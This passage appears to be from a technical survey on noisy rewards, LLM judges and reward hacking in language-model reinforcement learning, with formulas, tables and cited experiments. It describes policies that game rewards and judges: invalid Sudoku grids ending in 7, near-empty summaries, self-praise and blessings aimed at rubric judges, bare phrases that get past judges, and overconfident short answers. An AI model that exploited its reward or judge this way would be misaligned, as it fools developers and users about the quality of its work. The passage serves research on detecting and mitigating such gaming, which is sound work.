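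Language-model judges are often more consistent with themselves than people are, but their consistency depends on the task and the setup. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several judges three times on the same texts. On the SummEval summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent about coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent about fluency. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, alpha for agreement across runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

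A year later, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reported far higher alphas, between 0.93 and 0.99 for a dozen judges on MT-Bench. Newer models cannot fully explain the increase, because the highest alpha, 0.992, came from the small eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, whose model family was also in the earlier study. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, is one setting that can make such a difference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores at temperatures of 0.7 and zero and attributed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs to the temperature, depending on the judge. Each judge's average strictness hardly changed.

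High self-agreement therefore rules out only random error, not systematic bias. On JudgeBench, another test in *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same self-agreement, with alphas of 0.979 and 0.978. But when the two answers swapped places in the prompt, Qwen changed its verdict in 36.7% of cases and Gemini in 2.0%. Asking Qwen again with the answers in the same order would not correct this error.

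Where the verdicts vary, repeating them is practical for a few texts but takes a lot of compute for thousands of rollouts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needs 11 verdicts, on average, to have a 95% probability of matching the majority of 50. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 texts per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models in its ranking. The scores of two neighbouring prefixes may differ just as little, and each is estimated from only a handful of rollouts.

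### Learning from noisy ratings

Training can succeed with scores that are too noisy to judge a single text, because each update changes the policy only slightly and the errors average out over many prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a translation model. They treated BLEU as the true quality, added simulated rating errors, and gave the model one rating per translation during a single pass over about 165,000 sentences. They computed the baseline for each word with a value network trained by regression on the same noisy ratings.

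Training on scores without errors raised the average BLEU score by 2.82 points for translation from German and 1.08 for translation from Chinese. Errors with a fifth of the variance of real ratings made no difference. Errors as large as those of real raters cut the gain by about 30%, and the models still improved when the variance was five times as high. Noise seems to matter even less for choosing between whole translation systems, which pools the scores of many sentences. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (2020) tested similar simulated errors on that task and found little effect overall.

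Kreutzer and colleagues averaged human raters' scores for 800 translations, trained a reward model on them and used that model for reinforcement learning. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1. A reward model trained on exact, computed scores for the same translations reached 28.2, so the raters' noise made almost no difference at this scale. Training directly on exact scores for every new translation reached 32.5, which suggests that the small number of rated translations limited the result more than the noise did. But in an earlier attempt at an online shop, a policy failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users gave to translated product titles. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect those ratings were too unreliable.

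### Learning from flipped marks

For pass-or-fail marks, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors should affect GRPO. In their simplified model, the average difference in credit between a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the verifier passes. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

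As long as $J$ is positive, its size should then affect only the speed of learning, although the delay can be long. With exact marks, the share of wrong answers late in training falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time. If the verifier rejects some right answers, the share falls only in inverse proportion to the time itself, so reducing it a hundredfold takes a hundred times as long instead of ten. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipped marks at various rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

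An experiment by Lv and colleagues, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, shows that a weak signal can be enough for training. PPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the marks for 40% of the questions were flipped, a rate at which $J$ is only 0.2. With correct marks, accuracy reached 75.9%.

There is reason to distrust results with Qwen models on this benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when another group trained it with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. The model may have seen the problems before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of the text. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, however, the policy did not learn when half the marks were flipped, so the gain with 40% flipped does seem to depend on the remaining signal. Part of the improvement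 from 4.8% may still come from the policy learning to present answers in the expected form.

$J$ does not fully predict whether training will succeed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the marks were flipped, although $J$ was then 0.4, twice as high as in the successful Qwen run. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tolerance to random errors depends on the model. It also depends on the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes, penalised distance from the starting model and left out the usual clipping, which limits the size of each update. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

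The penalty matters because noisy marks shrink the average reward signal but not the penalty. The policy then settles closer to where it started, and longer training may not correct this. Noise that only slows learning in the simplified model can therefore lower final accuracy in practice.

#### Which mistakes cost more

Rad and colleagues found in experiments that, at equal $J$, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy at $J = 0.3$ was 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% when all answers were marked correctly.

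The formula for the credit suggests a reason. For a policy that answers correctly 20% of the time, with $J = 0.3$, the difference in credit between a right and a wrong answer is 1.26 if all the errors are false negatives but only 0.70 if all are false positives. False positives pass many wrong answers in groups where a pass would otherwise be rare and informative. For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time the two figures are reversed, so false positives need not be the more harmful error on easy problems.

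It also matters whether the errors strike single answers or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems with three tests each, where the reward is the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in four different patterns. The table gives the final score on 90 held-out problems, checked with correct tests, and the number of runs in brackets:

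| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct results) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for all answers in a group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results for all answers in a group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All results for one answer | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| A single test result for one answer | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Flipping the scores of answers separately lowered performance by 2 to 5 points, while flipping the scores of whole groups lowered it by at most a tenth of a point. Most of the noisy settings had one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

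Plesner and colleagues explain why a policy can learn despite whole-group flips. GRPO's credits depend only on comparisons within the group, so inverting every reward reverses the sign of every credit. If this happens with probability $p$, the average credit is $1-2p$ times the correct one, and it has the correct sign as long as $p$ is below one half. If all the rewards in a group are equal, they remain equal after the flip and cause no update. Flipping rewards separately can change the order of the answers within a group and create differences where there were none, as in the group of eight wrong answers above.

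For Qwen3 8B, whole-group flips at rates of up to 20% changed the average of two late evaluations by less than one point, although the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. A rate of 30% lowered the average by 2.0 points, and performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. The errors were also redrawn each time a problem came up again, so later passes could correct earlier ones. A real verifier may make the same mistake on the same problem every time. Its errors on different answers to the same problem are probably partly correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although shared difficulty may account for part of it.

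The flip experiments all score whole answers to problems in mathematics, code or science, so they do not measure the value of a half-written summary. Taking a maximum over completions or a difference between neighbouring values there would add the problems described earlier. Nguyen and colleagues' translation experiment is closer to this case because its value network had to learn prefix values from noisy ratings, but its sentences averaged only 18 words.

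### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows the verifier's error rates, the equation for the observed value can be solved for the true one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction. It replaces each mark $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

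With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$. A wrong answer's averages 0. The mean corrected reward over rollouts is therefore an unbiased estimate of the prefix value. The correction does not make the estimate more precise, because dividing by $J$ scales the noise and the differences between prefixes by the same factor. Distinguishing success rates of 0.55 and 0.45 still takes about 390 rollouts per prefix.

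The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It multiplies the gradient for each answer by $\rho^-$ if the answer passes and by $\rho^- - 1$ if it fails. When $\rho^-$ is 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so the update mostly makes rejected answers less likely. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update points in the same direction as with correct marks. The forward correction also avoids dividing by $J$, which can make the backward correction unstable when $J$ is small.

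This guarantee adds little in a plain policy gradient, where the uncorrected marks already point the update the right way on average. Random errors at fixed rates only scale the average update by $J$. The forward weight is the mark minus the constant $1-\rho^-$, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update. Any benefit in practice therefore has to come from other parts of the training. The backward correction restores the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both corrections also replace GRPO's usual credits, because GRPO's rescaling within each group would cancel the backward correction.

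Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on six sets of mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With random errors at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, both corrections brought accuracy close to that of training on correct marks. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using deliberately wrong error rates in the corrections. The backward correction still worked well when the assumed rates were too low, but got worse as they rose above the true rates, because the divisor became too small. The forward correction gave similar results for assumed false-negative rates between 0.1 and 0.3, which fits the view that it acts as a fixed baseline whose exact level matters little.

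In real training, the error rates must be estimated. Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. If a rule-based checker accepts 60 of 100 answers, and the second model overturns 3 of 10 sampled rejections, about 12 of the 40 rejected answers were probably right. The estimated false-negative rate is $12/(12+60) = 0.17$. The calculation assumes that the checker accepts no wrong answers and that the second model is reliable.

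The gains with a real checker were smaller than with artificial noise. Average accuracy over the six sets, in percent, was:

| Model | Rule-based checker | Checker with second opinions | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

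Using the second opinions to set the correction raised accuracy for all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Using them directly as marks lowered accuracy for three of the four.

A further test violated the assumption of fixed error rates. The verifier passed 20% of the wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of the right answers in ordinary formats but 45% of those in riskier ones, such as decimals. $J$ was positive for both kinds of format, at 0.75 and 0.35. Yet training on the uncorrected marks lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The corrections can therefore work when the error rates depend somewhat on the text. But in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the forward correction did not help even with the true error rates, because the answer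 key contained the model's own typical mistakes and so favoured particular wrong answers that the policy was already likely to give.

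## Scores that measure something other than quality

A judge may give a high score to a confident but wrong explanation every time it reads one. Repeated scores and extra rollouts cannot correct this, because the same error comes back each time. If the random errors average to zero, the mean score of many rollouts from a prefix approaches

$$V_u(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[q(y;x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[b(y;x)\big],$$

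where both averages run over the policy's completions of the prefix. More rollouts estimate this sum more precisely, but a reader cares only about the first part.

If the utilities in the court summary are the true quality and the judge scores garbled explanations at 0.6 instead of 0.3, continuation B averages 0.69 instead of 0.48, above A's 0.60. The estimate for B exceeds A's value 76% of the time with four rollouts and 99.7% of the time with sixteen, so the extra rollouts make the wrong ranking almost certain.

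The judge's error also affects the shaping reward for the first words of B. If the policy picks A and B equally often, the opening sentence has a value of 0.645 under this judge, and choosing B earns a shaping reward of +0.045. With a judge that measured true quality, the same choice would earn −0.06. The policy is therefore rewarded for starting on the explanation, before it has written anything false. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not prevent this, because the policy that shaping preserves is the best one under the wrong utility.

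The damage also depends on whether the program values a prefix by the average score of its completions or by the best one. If a feature adds 0.3 to the score and appears in one completion in a hundred, it raises the average by only 0.003 but can raise the best score by the full 0.3.

### Three ways to reward the wrong feature

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways a learned reward can come to favour bad texts. The training labels may be wrong, a harmless feature may happen to accompany good texts in the data, or the policy may write texts unlike any in the data. They tested each of these with Sudoku, where a program can check the true quality of every output. The prompt gives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid, row by row, and the policy writes the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimated probability that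 the finished grid is valid.

| Fault in the classifier's training data | Accuracy on held-out data | Mean reward in training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| All grids end in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

(The figures for reward and validity in the middle row cover the first 1,500 training steps.)

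The first experiment used a million grids, so the 500 wrong labels made up 0.05% of the data. No other grid in the set ended in 7. Every grid ending in 7 was therefore labelled valid, and the classifier accepted all 1,000 invalid ones that Pang and colleagues tried. Soon about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference answers. A policy that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time. The held-out data came from the same source and had the same wrong labels, so the mistake did not lower the classifier's measured accuracy.

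This design makes the error unusually easy to learn. About one valid grid in nine would normally end in 7, and those grids would have contradicted the false labels. Real data usually contains some counterexamples like these, although there could be very few if the mislabelled texts are on a rare topic.

In the second experiment, all the labels were correct. Because 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repetition in their last nine numbers, the classifier could score almost perfectly by checking only for that. During training, grids without a repetition received an average reward of 0.999 if they were valid and 0.983 if they were not. Once the policy had learned to avoid repetition, getting the rest of the grid right added almost nothing to its reward, and 92.8% of its grids without a repetition were invalid. A per-word reward for translation failed in the same way when the policy learned to insert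 ellipses.

The third classifier was trained only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids with any other ending.

Pang and colleagues found similar failures with real text. In one task, the policy had to write a summary that agreed with every article in a news cluster. The reward came from a classifier that checked summaries against the articles with 79% accuracy. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens. An almost empty summary contradicts nothing, and the classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens to show whether such outputs were acceptable.

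The translation experiments used BLEURT, a metric trained on expert ratings. The average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more repetitive as the score rose. Only 0.02% of the translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, and BLEURT scored the policy's repetitive translations about as highly as its normal ones (42.7 and 42.3).

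These experiments show that reward gaming can happen with an accurate reward model, but not how often it does. In the Sudoku tests, Pang and colleagues set the penalty for diverging from the starting model to the value that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming.

### Proxies for the quality of a summary

ROUGE is a much less reliable measure of quality for summaries than these classifiers were for Sudoku grids. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four machine summaries and one human reference, and five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE.

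A reward has to pick out the best summaries of an article. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article. Only 39% to 41% of the summaries that ROUGE classed as good met this definition. Picking at random could do nearly as well, since up to two of the five summaries of each article can be good. ROUGE is more useful for comparing whole systems, where averaging over many articles reduces the effect of its mistakes on single summaries. Reinforcement learning doesn't benefit from this averaging because it compares summaries of the same article.

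Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings. The model takes the article and the summary as input and needs no reference summary. Its scores agreed with human judgments significantly better than ROUGE did, and human raters preferred summaries from policies trained with it.

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) later trained reward models on choices between two summaries instead of ratings. Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a policy keeps training on a learned reward. They plotted the score from a second "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality, against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Typically, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls while the training reward continues to rise, a pattern called overoptimisation.

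A small example reproduces the shape. Suppose the starting policy writes three kinds of summary:

| Kind of summary | Share at the start | True quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Full of unsupported claims | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The utility is exact for 999 summaries in 1,000, so a test on the starting policy's output would find almost nothing wrong with it. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each text's starting probability by $\exp(u/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering $\beta$ makes it pursue the utility harder:

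| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Mean utility | Mean true quality | Share with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 3.16 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 35% |
| 0.025 | 6.61 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 97% |

At first the policy raises its score mainly by writing more good summaries, because they are a hundred times as common as the bad summaries that score higher. Under stronger optimisation, the bad summaries' higher scores outweigh their rarity, and the policy writes more of them.

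### Judges and rubrics

Language-model judges need neither a reference nor a set of human ratings for each new task. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and use the share of criteria met as the reward. The reward can be wrong because the judge is mistaken about whether the text meets a criterion, or because the rubric leaves out something important.

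Gupta and Joshi report that rubric judges mostly err by giving undeserved credit. Judged against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria for medical answers and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones. For science the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. During medical training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, this share showed no such trend. The strong judge made the verdicts more accurate but did not fix the rubric itself. When other judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts.

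These errors are hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows the true quality and a judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge's scores. An ordinary judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy with each feature, once on instruction-following questions and once on health questions, for eight runs in total.

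The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of them. Its total reward kept rising, while the ordinary judge's score fell or stopped improving. This began after 68 to 478 training steps. In most runs, the feature's frequency then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

A benchmark of instruction following confirmed the damage after training. The starting policy scored 31.7, a policy trained without an added bias scored 33.3, and a policy trained with the bias for self-praise scored 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language-model judge, the self-praising policy scored higher than the one trained without the bias (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also favours the style the policy had learned, and a second judge that shares the first one's weakness is a poor check.

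Learned rewards have a well-known bias toward longer outputs. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), PPO increased the average output of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 142 to 341 tokens. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but ROUGE-L against reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1.

### Paraphrases that outscore people

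The paraphrasing experiments of Lee and colleagues show that a very high score can be hard to interpret. PPR's paraphrases of the Quora questions had a utility score of about 96, compared with 79 for the human references. If the utility measured quality, these small models would be far better at paraphrasing than people.

The formula suggests another explanation. BERT-iBLEU combines a meaning score $m$, which measures how closely the output matches the source, with the BLEU overlap between them:

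$$\text{BERT-iBLEU} = \frac{5}{\dfrac{4}{m} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{BLEU}}}.$$

BERT-iBLEU combines a meaning score with a penalty for BLEU overlap with the source, and an exact copy scores zero. BLEU multiplies the overlaps for runs of one, two, three and four words, so without special smoothing it is zero if the two sentences share no run of four. A near-copy that changes a word often enough to break up every run of four therefore avoids the penalty entirely, and it keeps a high meaning score because most of the words are still there. With zero overlap, a near-copy with a meaning score of 0.95 gets 96, while a freer human paraphrase with a meaning score of 0.75 gets 79.

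Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both PPR and its closest rival, BRIO, learned to exploit this by copying up to three words at a time. One source caption described an office cubicle with four different types of computers. PPR changed "with" to "containing" and "four" to "4", and dropped "of", so its output was ungrammatical and still not much of a paraphrase.

They also tried a utility that penalises unnatural wording. It lowered T5's BERT-iBLEU on captions from 96.10 to 90.55, so part of the original score probably came from awkward near-copies. The new utility had weaknesses too. In the published examples, BRIO described yellow fruits as orange and a small television as large. PPR kept the fruits yellow but left out the television's size.

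Human annotators preferred PPR to BRIO by only 24% to 18%. Distinguishing a lead this small from chance takes about 440 comparisons, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many they made. Even a reliable lead would be little help in judging PPR's score of 96, because BRIO also scored above 95. The utility therefore predicts a near tie, and if both methods exploit the same weakness in it, comparing them cannot reveal that weakness.

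PPR's lead over the model trained on human examples alone is more informative because it is much larger. PPR wrote better text than that model, which often copied its source. But no annotator compared PPR's text with the human references, so the experiment provides no evidence that PPR paraphrases better than people.

A model can score above the references without gaming the metric. The caption references scored only 73.61, partly because two people describing the same picture often mention different things, so their captions are poor paraphrases of each other. A score far above the references is still a reason to read the outputs and have people compare them directly with the references.

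### When a policy can exploit an error

A policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the feature that triggers it and earns more when it does. A one-parameter model makes both conditions precise. Let $f$ be the share of the policy's texts that have the feature, and let $A$ be the average utility of texts with it minus the average of those without it. If a single parameter $z$ controls the share through $f = \sigma(z)$, the policy gradient is

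$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{dz} = f(1-f)\,A.$$

For a rare feature, the gradient is close to $f \times A$. With an advantage of 0.3, a feature in 1% of texts has a gradient of about 0.003. If the feature appears in one text in 10,000, the gradient is a hundred times smaller, and a program that samples a few thousand texts may never sample one with the feature.

A feature's advantage is what it adds to the score minus any quality the text loses. A feature that adds 0.3 to the score but usually lowers true quality by 0.2 still has an advantage of 0.1. If it lowers quality by 0.4, the advantage is negative and training makes the feature rarer. When a verifier accepts every answer that has the feature, the advantage is $1-p$ for a policy that otherwise succeeds with probability $p$. The incentive to game the verifier is therefore largest on hard problems, with an advantage of 0.9 on problems the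 policy solves 10% of the time but only 0.1 on those it solves 90% of the time.

Arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues fit this account. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy followed the product of the feature's advantage and its initial frequency. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain keyword, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. When it accepted answers containing a different phrase, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a verifier that accepted the feature only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

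The runs of Wang and colleagues point to a related factor. For each bias they measured whether the feature tended to appear in successful answers during the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means that it appeared more often in successes than in failures:

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
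| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that accompany good answers get reinforced along with them, so the policy learns to exploit the bias sooner. But six runs are too few to separate this effect from the effect of how often the feature appeared at the start. The policy never exploited two of the biases, one for blessings in instruction-following and one for the format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that both features were too rare in those tasks.

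Some features are also hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues prompted the policy directly for each feature, it produced the words, the blessings and the self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but the format in only 66%. Exploitation of the format also spread most slowly, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The size of the bonus may have made no difference because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

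Some judges are very easy to exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and generic opening phrases with no answer after them got past one 70-billion-parameter judge 80.6% of the time on average, and past the most resistant model listed 6.0% of the time. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to such a phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. A policy can easily reach an empty or very short text from almost any starting point, so developers should check how their judge scores such texts before training.

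Accuracy on a fixed set of texts is a poor measure of these risks because the policy's output keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

### Remedies and their limits

A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model protects less against common features than rare ones. If one starting text in ten has a feature, a policy can always produce it with a KL divergence of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is then 0.12, less than a bonus of 0.3. In the BLEURT experiment, Pang and colleagues found that repetition remained a problem even with a strong penalty. The starting model may give high probability to repetitive or overly short text. Where few good references exist, the policy also has to move away from the starting model to improve.

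Pang and colleagues also cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that a stronger penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, but only changed how quickly the gold score converged. The penalty then works much like early stopping, which ends training near the peak of the overoptimisation curve. Both require someone to find the peak, which is not visible in the training reward. In the example with three kinds of summary, utility keeps rising smoothly as quality begins to fall.

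A sample of human ratings could reveal the peak, and reading the training logs may also help. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that compares outputs from different stages of training and looks for a feature that is becoming more common, without access to the separate bias scores. In the six runs with exploitation, it placed the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that checked each step on its own missed three of the six. However, each run had only one added bias, whereas real judges have several that may grow together. The agent also detects the problem without correcting the reward.

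Averaging several reward models reduces errors that they do not share. Beigi and colleagues compared this with other remedies for length bias on the Llama model:

| Training | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 142 | 22.8 | – |
| PPO | 341 | 24.1 | 56.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 261 | 23.5 | 57.6 |
| Average of several reward models | 219 | 23.6 | 58.8 |
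| Reward model that separates length from quality | 192 | 24.3 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial auditing | 157 | 25.0 | 67.2 |

The average removed only about 60% of the added length. Reward models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and so do judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges provide only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation $r$, the effective number of independent votes is $9/(1+8r)$, so two votes correspond to a correlation of 0.44.

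Beigi and colleagues' own method, adversarial auditing, trains one policy to find texts that the reward model overrates, and a classifier to detect such texts from the reward model's internal activations. When the final policy is trained, the classifier lowers the reward for suspicious texts. The method has the best results in the table, but the win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgments, and ROUGE-L is also an imperfect measure. The classifier stays fixed while the final policy trains, so it can miss exploits that the first policy never found.

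A more direct way to address the fault is to have people rate the policy's latest texts and retrain the reward model on those ratings, so that bad texts with high scores enter the data with correct labels. Pang and colleagues consider this effective if there is enough money for many rounds, which can be hard to afford when the raters have to be professional translators. The method also assumes that the raters recognise the fault, because if they share a bias, new labels reinforce it.

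The labels may have to arrive very often. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at every tenth step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing a full collapse took a correct verifier at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the favoured feature. Retraining a judge on known weaknesses has a similar limit. It cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42, but a new search found other weaknesses that worked against the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

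### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often fix a known bias by subtracting it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with a penalty on length. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on the reward

$$\tilde u(y;x) = u(y;x) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100},$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each setting. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points of reward.

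The penalty shortened the answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

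Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so when a policy is trained to be brief, dropping them tends to raise its reward in two ways. Removing the reward for length leaves the reward for confidence in place. Brevity may also have hurt accuracy directly by leaving less room to work out an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, which suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge.

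Ordinary tests score a reward model on a fixed set of texts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can always distinguish a successful correction of the reward model's bias from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the test includes the true quality of every text. The outcome depends on what the policy writes after training, which depends partly on the starting model. They construct four starting models for which the same corrected reward gets identical test results but leads to different outcomes.

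Lamparth and colleagues applied a published method for removing length bias to five reward models. When they pooled the answers to all prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the scores still depended on length. After the correction, four of the five models scored shorter answers higher on a set of general instructions, and all five scored longer answers higher on school arithmetic. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then lowered arithmetic accuracy by 3.6 points for one of the models.

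Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on texts written by policies trained with it, starting from at least two different models. They also recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Their proposed test still requires a measure of true quality, and a good result applies only to the features that were measured.

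## Partial rewards as a training signal

An intermediate reward can be wrong even when the final score is right. A value network may overrate an opening, or a model that scores single steps may score filler highly. The effect on what the policy learns depends on how the training program turns values into rewards. If each reward is a change in a potential, later rewards cancel the error. Many programs use the values in other ways, and the errors can then add up over a text.

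### Why a wrong potential can leave the best text unchanged

The theorem of Ng and colleagues takes only one line to derive for text. With shaping, the rewards for a finished text $y$ add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} R'_t = u(y;x) + \Phi(x,y) - \Phi(x) = u(y;x) - \Phi(x).$$

When the shaping rewards are summed over a text, the potential of each intermediate prefix is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the end value $\Phi(x,y)$, which is zero by design, and the start value $\Phi(x)$ remain. Shaping therefore adds the same constant, $-\Phi(x)$, to the reward of every text for the same prompt, and the text with the highest utility still has the highest reward. The ranking of policies by average reward also stays the same.

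This holds however bad the potential is. Suppose the opening sentence of the court summary has a potential of 0.5, and the potential is absurdly wrong after that, at −1 for continuation A and 2 for continuation B:

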